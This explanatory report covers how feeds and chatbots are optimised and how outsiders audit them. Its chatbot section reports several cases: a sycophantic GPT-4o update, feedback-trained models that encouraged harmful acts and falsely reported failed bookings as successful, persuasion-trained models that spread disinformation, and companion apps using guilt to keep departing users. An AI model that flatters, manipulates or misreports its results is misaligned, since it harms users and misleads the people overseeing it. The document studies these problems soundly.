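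With 15 people, the exact percentages are unreliable, though the differences are large. The watch-time figures are also shares of the total, so they don't show whether people watched less YouTube overall. Someone who asks for fewer addictive videos may want to watch less, which is the result a platform has most reason to avoid.

### What companies have adopted

Survey signals are the most widely adopted of these approaches. Pinterest, like Facebook and YouTube, has used surveys to improve its recommendations, according to Social Media Today. Bridging has a narrower role. X uses it to choose which Community Notes (corrections users write for one another's posts) to display, and Meta once used it as a signal for ranking comments. Bluesky offers thousands of feeds built by outsiders, but Barua and colleagues note that few users of such platforms ever build their own.

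Meta argues that likes and watch time capture short-term value but miss the interests that bring people back. It does not describe its survey term as a sacrifice, and it reports that every use of the new model it tested improved retention. The company changed its scoring formula but judged the change by a metric it already cared about. If engineers choose the survey weight in the same way, users' answers will count only as far as they help retention.

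Jason Burton, a researcher on a 2026 experiment with other ways of selecting content, expects platforms to hesitate when an alternative threatens their business. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, he and his colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes such rules. Platforms would let users switch between recommenders, and would have to give minors one that serves their long-term interests by default, which would help those who never open the settings. They would also withhold each design change from some users for at least 12 months, long enough to catch some of the slow losses that a short test misses, and publish the combined results. They would disclose the metrics they use to judge the teams that build their recommenders. The public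 would then know if a company added a survey term and announced a new purpose but still rewarded its engineers for time spent.

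## Can outsiders work out a feed's objective by watching what it shows?

Few platforms disclose the metrics they use to judge their recommenders, so outsiders trying to identify a feed's objective usually have to start from the feed itself. In principle, the order of the posts reveals something about the formula that produced it.

### From an order to a weight

In the earlier example, Post A had a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and Post B had 4% and 6%. Suppose a researcher knows these predictions, knows that the formula has only these two terms, and sees Post B above Post A. If L is the weight on a like and R is the weight on a reply, the order implies that

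0.04L + 0.06R > 0.10L + 0.01R

so R/L must be above 1.2, the ratio at which the two posts tie. More pairs narrow the range, as these invented ones do:

| Higher post (like, reply) | Lower post (like, reply) | What the order implies |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, 6% | 10%, 1% | R/L is above 1.2 |
| 12%, 2% | 5%, 3% | R/L is below 7 |
| 3%, 4% | 9%, 2% | R/L is above 3 |
| 8%, 1% | 3%, 2% | R/L is below 5 |

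After four comparisons, the ratio must lie between 3 and 5. Another pair narrows that range only if its tipping point falls inside it. Ten more pairs that each cut the range in half would reduce its width from 2 to about 0.002, but a researcher can't request such pairs and has to wait for the feed to supply them. A longer formula also has more ratios to work out, from one for two reactions to 59 for a formula with sixty predictions, like X's.

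Even with perfect data, outsiders could learn only the ratios between a feed's ranking weights, because weights of 1 and 4 put every post in the same order as weights of 10 and 40.

### Why the calculation fails on a real feed

The main obstacle is that platforms do not disclose their predictions. A researcher might estimate that Post B has a 6% chance of a reply because 6% of people replied to it. But the platform makes a separate prediction for each viewer, and it may have predicted only 2% for someone who rarely replies to anything. The same order would then imply 0.04L + 0.02R > 0.10L + 0.01R, so R/L would have to be above 6. That contradicts the last row of the table, even though the researcher recorded the feed's order correctly. A platform could also overestimate the chance of every reply by a factor of two, halve the weight on replies, and produce exactly the same feed.

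Other terms in the formula cause a similar problem. If the viewer follows Post B's author and the formula adds a bonus for that, any bonus larger than 0.06L would put Post B first, even with a reply weight of zero.

Researchers rarely know which posts the system had to choose from. A feed full of angry posts may come from a formula that rewards anger, a week of angry news, or a user who follows angry accounts. Some formulas are also impossible to tell apart. If posts that get twice as many likes also get twice as many replies, any positive weights on likes and replies will rank the posts in the same order.

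Most researchers therefore ask a narrower question: how does the feed change when one thing about the user changes? Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, write the quantity they want to measure as a difference between two averages:

response = average outcome with signal 1 − average outcome with signal 0, for the same behaviour

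The outcome might be the share of toxic posts, and the two signals might be stated ages of 25 and 55 on user profiles. The profiles have to behave the same way because real users of those ages also click on different things, so comparing their feeds would mix the platform's response to age with its response to clicks.

### Accounts that differ in one habit

To control behaviour, many researchers use scripted accounts, or sock puppets, which software runs on fixed instructions. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) compared accounts that behaved alike except in one respect. Following a creator changed the feed more than anything else tested, and watching a video for longer had only a slightly larger effect than liking it.

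Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated the experiment in early 2025 (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025) and got a different result. Watching now had the strongest effect and following came second. Liking had an effect only when the account consistently liked videos on certain subjects. In each test, two new accounts went through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. In one test, the first account watched every video once, while the second played a video four times if it was tagged with a subject such as cooking, cats or gaming.

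TikTok may have changed in the three years between the studies, but the newer results are fragile too. Two accounts that behaved identically got feeds whose hashtags were only 10% similar on average, compared with 35% in the earlier study. The main evidence that watching affects the feed was a drop of only about 1% to 2% in the similarity between the watching account's feed and its partner's, which is small compared with that random variation.

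The choice of measure also changed the answer. TikTok tends to show less popular videos as it learns a person's tastes, so falling view counts can indicate personalisation. By this measure, liking videos or following creators at random increased personalisation, but watching random videos for longer did not. The popularity of the videos shown fell by 67% for accounts that liked or followed, against 18% for their partners, and by 2% for accounts that watched for longer, against 38% for their partners.

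The most serious problem is that TikTok's recommender may never have received some of the signals whose influence the experiment was meant to measure. After the experiment, the team used European data protection law to request the accounts' records from TikTok. The viewing histories were almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website had the same gap. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that watching matters more than liking.

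Even a flawless experiment with scripted accounts would not measure the weights in the scoring formula. A past like can change the system's predictions about every kind of reaction to the next video, whereas the weight on a like determines how much a predicted future like counts. X, for example, gives viewing time very little weight, yet it learns what people want partly from what they have viewed. Researchers can therefore use scripted accounts to test whether watching changes a feed most, but not whether the formula mainly rewards watching.

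### Steering TikTok towards a subject

Researchers can also let software choose its actions in order to push a feed in a given direction. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, designed a program that learns by trial and error which actions make TikTok show more videos on a chosen subject and in a chosen mood. Each video gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for how well it fits the subject and one for how sad it is. The program then earns

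reward = 1 − distance from the target / √2

If the target is sad videos about mental health, represented as (1, 1), a cheerful video about mental health scores (1, 0). Its distance from the target is 1, so its reward is about 0.29.

Learning this way would take thousands of videos for each target, so the researchers tested a simpler rule on the TikTok phone app. The program liked every video that a classifier matched to the target and skipped the rest. After at least 100 videos, once it had liked four of the last ten, it skipped the next 50 to test whether the effect lasted.

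After about 100 videos, an account looking for pets had seen three times as many matching videos as one that only scrolled, and an account looking for sports had seen twice as many. An account looking for sad videos about mental health had also seen about twice as many by the time it stopped liking them. That rose to three times as many, even though the account skipped every video after that. Looking for sad videos regardless of subject made no visible difference.

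Le's team suspects that TikTok personalises by subject more than by mood. That is possible, but each experiment used only one account, and the classifier mislabelled the mood of about one in five videos in a manual check, so the team could have missed a real effect of mood. The results for subjects are more convincing because the differences were large. They are evidence that a few dozen likes can fill a feed with distressing videos, which a regulator would want to know. But a system built to maximise viewing time would respond to those likes in much the same way as one built to give people what they ask for.

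### Records that users donate

Scripted accounts only partly reproduce how people behave. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the records of 347 real TikTok users, who had requested their data under European law and donated it. The records covered 9.2 million views of 4.9 million videos.

The researchers counted a video as "exploiting" a person's interests if it was connected to something the person had done before, for instance if it shared a hashtag with a video they had recently liked. They counted the others as "exploring", meaning TikTok was trying something new. Between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos exploited known interests, and liking and following influenced personalisation most.

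These percentages depend on the sorting rule, because two videos can share a common hashtag by coincidence. The researchers checked their method against scripted accounts and a random baseline, which helps, but a deeper limitation is that donated records can't show which signals TikTok responded to. People who like videos on a subject also watch them for longer, search for the subject and talk about it with friends, so any of these could be why TikTok shows them more. The records also leave out the videos TikTok passed over, so researchers can't compare them with the ones it showed.

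### A ranking with a known objective

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one at least gives researchers a second selection of posts. Morosini's team did this on X with 1,120 accounts over 24 days from election day in November 2024. The language model GPT-4o played 14 invented people, each with 80 accounts. It read every post and decided whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account had four sessions a day on the "For You" feed and four on the "Following" feed. The researchers calculated

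amplification = (share of posts in For You / share in Following − 1) × 100%

Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed and were amplified by 39%, so they made up about 5.4% of For You. For left-leaning users, toxic posts were amplified by 80%, but there was no clear effect for right-leaning users.

The researchers also used these accounts to test whether X responds to a user's apparent age, gender or location. Of 18 average effects, two were statistically significant, but neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the researchers looked at each invented person separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice the number expected by chance. X therefore seems to respond to these signals in ways that differ between users and cancel out on average, though it's not possible to tell which of the 26 effects are real.

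Morosini and colleagues point out that For You also draws on posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Switching feeds therefore changes both the ranking and the pool of posts, and their figures measure the combined effect.

Amplification can also look like favouritism when there is none. *Auditing the audits* shows this with a simulated Twitter whose objective the researchers wrote themselves. They trained a model on 16.7 million tweet views recorded by volunteers' browsers, then built feeds for 6,363 real French accounts. Each tweet's score was the predicted chance of a like plus the predicted chance of a retweet, with no term for politics.

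When the researchers divided users by their politics, they found that this formula mostly showed people politicians they already agreed with. Compared with a chronological feed, it showed far-left users 42% more tweets from communist members of parliament and 31% fewer from the governing centrists. Across all users, it showed tweets by far-right members 70% more often, and an auditor who saw only that figure might conclude that the company favoured the far right.

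Far-left users also saw more tweets from some far-right politicians, which didn't fit this explanation. The researchers found that those politicians shared the users' hostility to elites, so the left-right scale alone was too crude a measure of agreement.

The simulation doesn't prove that Twitter's real tilt to the right had the same cause. The simulated amplification ranged from 12% to 108%, while Twitter's own researchers had found figures above 100% and as high as 153%, so the real system contained something the simple formula lacked.

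A chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because it favours people who post often and its contents depend on how many accounts a user follows. In the simulation, the typical tweet in the engagement feed was about two hours older than in the chronological feed for accounts that followed between 10 and 100 others, and nearly four hours older for a realistic range of accounts. An auditor who set up accounts that followed few others would underestimate how far the ranking departs from chronological order.

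Comparing identical posts removes differences in wording. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) examined 64,853 sets of posts with the same text in 250 Bluesky feeds. In a third of the sets, a feed showed one copy and left out another. Posts by authors a feed had never shown before scored 0.061 lower in reciprocal rank (1 divided by a post's position), enough to move a post from eighth place to about sixteenth. None of the 304 post features the researchers recorded explained the gap. A feed might favour familiar authors because its creator trusts them or because a model has learned from its own earlier choices, and the rankings look the same either way.

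### Separating the viewer from the recommender

The central dispute about YouTube has been whether its recommender leads people to extreme videos or whether they seek those videos out. Watching real users can't settle this, because it doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations. Researchers can also use test accounts that blindly follow recommendations, but these don't show what a real person would have chosen, so they can't settle it either.

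Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two. From the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, they picked 125 users, including far more heavy viewers of far-right videos than a random sample would. For each user, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had actually watched. Of the other three, one always chose the first video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage.

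The researchers treated the difference between the accounts as the part that came from the user:

user's preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following account watched

Suppose a person's next 60 videos have an average partisanship of 0.20, and the account that follows the sidebar averages 0.12. The person's own choices then account for the difference of 0.08. If the account averaged 0.28 instead, the recommender would be pushing towards more partisan videos than the person chose.

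On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

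This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommender was not steadily moving such viewers further to the right in early 2023, when the experiment took place. It doesn't cover the years before 2019, when YouTube began to demote borderline videos. The records also left out viewing on phones, and the accounts went through months' worth of viewing in two or three days.

The word "preference" is also slightly too strong. The people in the study had chosen their videos while using YouTube, so earlier recommendations had already influenced the histories that the researchers treated as the users' own choices. The comparison isolates the effect of starting to rely entirely on recommendations, but it can't show what someone would have wanted if YouTube had never recommended anything.

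Hosseinmardi and colleagues also didn't test why YouTube's recommendations were more moderate. The company may have been demoting extreme channels on purpose. But a system that maximised viewing time might have the same effect if people usually watch mainstream videos for longer.

### Attempts to recover the recommender itself

A few researchers have tried to identify the recommender more directly. In *Why am I seeing this?*, Guidotti, Patania and colleagues (2025) ask whether users' behaviour alone can reveal which recommender they have been using, without any record of the recommendations. For each recommender on a list of candidates, they train a model of user behaviour that assumes this candidate chose what users saw. They then add up the same penalty that LinkedIn's model minimises, −log p, where p is the probability the behaviour model gave to each thing that happened.

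The candidate with the lowest total of negative natural logs gives the observed behaviour the highest probability. Suppose two interactions took place, and one candidate's model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 while another's gave them 0.3 and 0.2. The totals are 1.61 and 2.81, so the first candidate is the better explanation.

In most of the tests, the right candidate won. The only one that beat it used information about the future, which no real recommender has. But the tests used artificial data based on networks of academics who write papers together, and the list of candidates always included the right one. The candidates were also very different. For example, one showed the most popular papers, and another was a neural network that learns from similar users. Distinguishing a reply weight of 5 from one of 13.5 would be much harder. If two objectives led to the same recommendations,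 the method couldn't separate them.

Outsiders can also train a copy of a recommender. *LLM4MEA* (2025) describes attacks in which someone gives a recommender many invented user histories, records the ranked lists it returns, and trains a second model to return the same lists. A good copy would predict what the original shows, but the person who trained it would have only a neural network's weights, with no statement of what the company wanted.

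In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) studied why tweets that link to unreliable sources get so much exposure. They started from the formula Twitter published in 2023 instead of inferring one from the feed, rebuilt the ranker and ran it in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 American election. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement with unreliable sources and 46% of the engagement with reliable ones. The formula adds up the different kinds of engagement, so many quick likes and retweets can make up for few replies.

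In the simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of unreliable sources compared with reliable ones, and sometimes increased it. A rule that held a tweet back until the system expected enough replies and quotes, however many likes it expected, worked much better. If the simulation is right, very different weights lead to similar exposure for unreliable sources, so someone who measured only that exposure would learn almost nothing about the weights.

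### Were outside inferences right?

The best chance to check outsiders' inferences came in March 2023, when Twitter published its formula a few weeks after Milli's team had collected the data for their audit. The audit found that the ranking picked angrier political tweets than people said they wanted. The formula favoured replies heavily, which is a plausible cause. But the team had not estimated how much a reply counted, and their results would have fitted a ratio of 5 to 1 about as well as the 27 to 1 in the code. The formula therefore supported their description of the feed but did not test any estimate of the weights.

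Outside studies of TikTok can be checked against its leaked equation. Boeker and Urman found that following an account had the strongest effect, yet the equation has no term for following. Their finding could still be right, because following can influence the equation's predictions without being one of the reactions it rewards. But anyone who read the finding as a list of TikTok's weights would have been badly misled. A Wall Street Journal investigation with more than 100 automated accounts concluded that watch time alone was a powerful signal, which fits the equation better, since two of its four terms concern playing the video.

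Such checks are harder when the published code and the feeds date from different times. Epstein's team used the 2023 code, in which a reply counted for 27 likes, to partly explain feeds from autumn 2024. By August 2026 a reply counted for 10, and outsiders don't know the ratio in 2024. The explanation depends only on replies having a high weight, so it may well still hold, but outsiders can't confirm it from the published numbers.

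Published code also leaves some numbers for outsiders to guess. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced posts backwards through about 615,000 lines of code from an earlier release, which X had updated in 2025. They found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The code did include a multiplier of 0.75 for posts from strangers, but this was a default that X could override on its servers. They argue that watching a feed can show how a system behaves but not why, and their own results suggest that reading the code often doesn't show why either.

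### What data researchers can get

As of 2026, the European Union offers researchers the best legal route to the missing data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to non-public data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, provided the data is necessary for assessing systemic risks such as harm to elections, public health or children. Article 40 does not mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer note that it does not exclude it either, and they expect requests for code to become more common.

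The most useful data for the two-post calculation would be a log of the candidate posts for each request, the system's predictions for each one and their final order. With this log, researchers could estimate the weights without having to guess the predictions. To learn what the company was trying to achieve, they would also need its launch metrics. A researcher who asked for either would have to explain how it bears on a systemic risk, since the law doesn't grant access merely to learn a company's aims.

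Article 38 requires the same platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender that isn't based on profiling. Researchers can compare the personalised feed with that version, even on a service that has no chronological option.

Without official access, researchers depend on methods that platforms can obstruct. TikTok banned five of Mosnar's accounts towards the end of the study and 15 more afterwards, and it banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team had to give up there. Repeating the earlier audits took about nine person-months of work over five months, partly because TikTok kept changing its website. Morosini and colleagues gave their accounts human-like pauses and matching locations to avoid suspension on X. They had a law clinic check the project, and they cite a 2018 American court decision that they read as allowing researchers to break a site's terms of service,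 though researchers elsewhere may not have that protection.

### Behaviour and purpose

Audits work best when they measure how a feed responds to a user's behaviour. If two sets of accounts differ only in one habit, and their feeds then differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can conclude that the habit caused the difference without knowing the feed's formula. Measurements of amplification are nearly as good if the researchers name the comparison feed and the date. Researchers can use either kind of evidence to show that a feed is exposing children to videos about self-harm, and a regulator can act on that whatever the company intended.

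It is much harder to work out why a company ranks posts as it does, and better data on rankings would solve only part of the problem. Imagine two companies that both give replies ten times the weight of likes. One does so because it found in tests that people who get replies come back more often. The other believes that conversation is good for people and would keep the weight even if visits fell. Their feeds are identical, so no audit can tell them apart until the two aims conflict. The public would need to see what each company does when a change improves conversation but reduces visits, and companies test most such changes in private.

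Outsiders can more easily rule an objective out than identify one. If a feed is already maximising some quantity, nobody should be able to raise that quantity by reordering or replacing a few posts. The extra time people spent on X in Stray's experiment, if it wasn't due to chance, is therefore evidence that the feed wasn't maximising time spent. But it would also fit a company that was trying to maximise time spent and not doing it very well.

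## Do chatbots and AI-generated feeds have objectives of the same kind?

A feed selects from items that already exist, while a chatbot writes a new response for each person. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that first learn to continue passages of text. Developers then train the models further on ratings of their answers. These ratings influence what users see, much as the weights in a feed's scoring formula do, but they take effect during training, before any user sees an answer.

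### Where the weights go

OpenAI describes how it trains ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI says the choice and weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves.

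LinkedIn trains its ranking model only to predict behaviour accurately, then applies its own preferences through the weights it gives those predictions. In a chatbot, the company's preferences are part of the training target. After training, they are spread across billions of internal numbers, so the running system has no readable table of weights like X's.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. A candid answer gets 0.8 for quality and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and has a 90% chance. If the reward is quality plus w times the chance of approval, the flattering answer wins when

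0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w

which means w is above 0.5. The staff of a feed could lower such a weight and see the result the next time someone opened the app. A chatbot's maker has to retrain the model, return to an older version or add corrective instructions.

User approval also affects which models reach the public. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test with a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If approval is both a training signal and a launch metric, the test is poorly suited to detecting a model that has learned to win approval in the wrong way.

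### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of good advice. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

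The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI launched the model after its standard evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users.

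OpenAI's account is unusually good evidence of how a chatbot's maker decides what to launch, because the company was describing its own mistake. It is weaker evidence of what caused the sycophancy, since OpenAI gave the rating signal as one example among several changes that each "may have played a part" and published no experiment that separated them. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over such problems even when A/B tests look good. That would reduce the influence of user approval on launches, though approval could remain a reward in training.

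### Training on users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when approval is the main reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

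In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. In another, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed and only the chatbot could see the error. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging harmful behaviour and the booking assistant was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

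The researchers then set up the therapy users so that only 2% approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with almost everyone else. Training would produce this strategy because it earns the most approval. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of good advice and two approve only of harmful encouragement. Giving everyone good advice earns 98% approval, giving everyone encouragement earns 2%, and giving each group what it likes earns 100%. A company tracking average approval would see the change from 98% to 100% as a small improvement.

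Two remedies worked only partly:

- The researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests.
- They used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying, but it learned to talk people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

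Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

The experiment used simulated users that the researchers designed to reward harm, so it can't show how often real ratings would have this effect. It does show that a model can find a small group of susceptible users without anyone intending it to. The models mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had, which is a simpler way to get approval than changing people's tastes over months. When the researchers tried rewarding results over longer conversations, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

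### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Companies and campaigns can also train models directly to persuade. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who each chose between two versions of every text. The researchers then trained the models on the version most of the simulated people preferred and, in a second method, also on the reasons they gave.

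The models had instructions to be truthful. GPT-4o then checked each text against the product description, biography or news article it was based on. The table shows the percentage of texts with each problem before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
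| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

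The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, reflects a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's social media posts. On the same task, Llama's disinformation rate fell by more than a quarter, while its posts won 52.4% of contests against the untrained model's. Success and dishonesty didn't always rise together in sales either. Qwen's pitches became less accurate but won 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

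For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen, which was trained by a different method. The trade-off is therefore less neat than the abstract suggests, though its general direction is still clear for campaign texts, where all the measures in the table got worse as both models won more votes.

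El and Zou also showed sales texts to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's text to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Training on a simulated audience can therefore make text more persuasive to humans. This doesn't show that the text was more persuasive because of false claims, since the checker found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches.

### Companion apps and the long goodbye

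Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Their users often announce that they are leaving, which gives the chatbot a chance to stop them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found explicit goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat records. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations.

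The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played a user 200 times on each app, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye. Two people judged whether the app's reply to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity, pressure or a similar tactic to keep the user there. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none.

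De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The control group got a polite farewell, and on average stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. People who instead read "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Four other tactics also kept people longer, including a message in which the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm.

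The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and many users were just being polite to the software. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time, but an app would still record all these messages as engagement.

In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. A company that judged its chatbot by conversation length might therefore keep such tactics, while one that tracked long-term retention would drop them, as with clickbait on Facebook.

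The difference between Flourish and the other apps fits their business models, since Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras. But the differences among the five commercial apps fit less well. Chai carried advertisements and had the lowest rate, while Replika carried none and had more than twice that rate. A model could also learn to plead from the fiction and human conversations in its training text, without any reward for longer chats. The audit is good evidence of what these apps do, but weaker evidence that their makers trained them to do it.

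### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI gained a stronger commercial reason to hold chatbot users' attention when it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The advertisements appear to adults on the free tier and on Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month at its American launch, but not to users on more expensive plans. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence answers and that they are labelled and kept separate from them. It also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

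The business grew quickly, and by the end of August its advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October the company reported advertising in 89 countries, over 100,000 advertisers and more than 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). The August rate works out to less than $1 per weekly user a year, while Facebook earned $3.18 per user a month in early 2022. The comparison is rough, partly because many ChatGPT users see no advertisements, but it suggests that OpenAI could earn much more if it chose to advertise more aggressively.

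OpenAI uses separate models and code for answers and advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Software turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching advertisements. A language model reads the chat and picks candidates, and an auction sets the price and position. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the advertisement appears below the answer.

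If the system works as described, an advertiser can't pay to change a sentence in the answer. But OpenAI could still choose between two versions of ChatGPT partly by how much advertising revenue each brings in. Its promise about time spent also doesn't specify which decisions it covers. OpenAI could leave time out of its training rewards and still consider usage when deciding what to launch, as it did in the A/B tests it described in 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether it does this now without seeing its current launch metrics.

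OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in November 2025 that advertising gives Google a reason to answer badly, saying that its search advertising depends on "Google doing badly", according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. The argument applies to ChatGPT too, since someone who gets a perfect recommendation has less reason to click on an ad beneath it. It applies less to a grocery ad below a good recipe.

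### What the advertising system knows

People tell a chatbot things they would not put in a search box, such as what they can afford and what worries them. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses advertisements based on the current topic, the user's past chats and their past reactions to advertisements. Users can turn off personalisation, and advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. During the test, OpenAI did not show advertisements alongside chats about health, mental health or politics, or on accounts it believed belonged to minors.

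The advertiser therefore learns little about the user, while OpenAI's own system can use a great deal of information. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or aim for results such as purchases, so OpenAI benefits from showing ads to people when they are most likely to click or buy. Meta also announced in October 2025 that it would use people's chats with its AI assistant to personalise posts and advertisements on its other services.

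OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which let a person who clicks on an advertisement talk to a chatbot sponsored by the business (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). The promise of independent answers applies only to the conversation before the click. The sponsored chatbot is much closer to the sales models in El and Zou's experiment, and the business has a strong incentive to tune it for sales.

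Anthropic, by contrast, said it would not put advertisements in its chatbot, Claude, and might offer cheaper subscriptions instead, according to Neowin's *OpenAI starts testing ads in ChatGPT in the U.S*. Without advertisements, Anthropic has no incentive to steer users towards a sponsor, but Claude may still flatter them because subscribers also like to hear that they are right.

### Feeds of generated video

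In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed of short AI-generated videos, called Vibes and Sora respectively. Such feeds can use the same kind of ranking formula as TikTok, but they apply it to a different pool of videos.

With X's August 2026 weights, Post A from the earlier example scores 0.10 and Post B scores 0.32. An ordinary feed has to choose between them. A system that could generate posts might produce a Post C with Post A's 10% chance of a like and Post B's 6% chance of a reply, which would score 0.35. If the company also trained the generator on these scores, the generator would increasingly produce posts that scored higher, including ones no human author had thought of or been willing to post.

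Whether a company trains its generator this way is separate from how it ranks the results. When users write a feed's prompts, they still supply many of the ideas, and the ranking influences what they ask for next. If the company generated videos for each viewer without a prompt, it would both make and rank them. It could keep what an author would have earned, and no outside author could refuse to make a profitable but misleading video.

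A newest-first version of an AI-generated feed would be a poor baseline because it would remove the ranking but keep any effect of engagement on the videos themselves. Researchers could measure how often the ranking favours angry videos and still miss that the generator had made all of them angrier.

### Why a chatbot's objective is harder to infer

A chatbot has no equivalent of a chronological feed to use as a baseline, because there is no record of the answers ChatGPT would have given without its reward signals. The closest substitute is the same model before training on feedback. El and Zou had that version, as did Williams's team, because both groups did the feedback training themselves. Companies rarely offer it to the public.

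Each answer is also new and usually private. Two people who ask the same question may get different wording because of chance, their earlier chats or their settings. On a feed, many users see the same post, so researchers can count how widely it spread.

A chatbot may persuade someone through the wording of a single phrase. "The cheaper model is fine for most people" and "the cheaper model is fine if you don't mind replacing it" can both be true, but the first would steer buyers toward the cheaper model and the second toward a more expensive one. Counting how often each brand appears would not reveal this difference.

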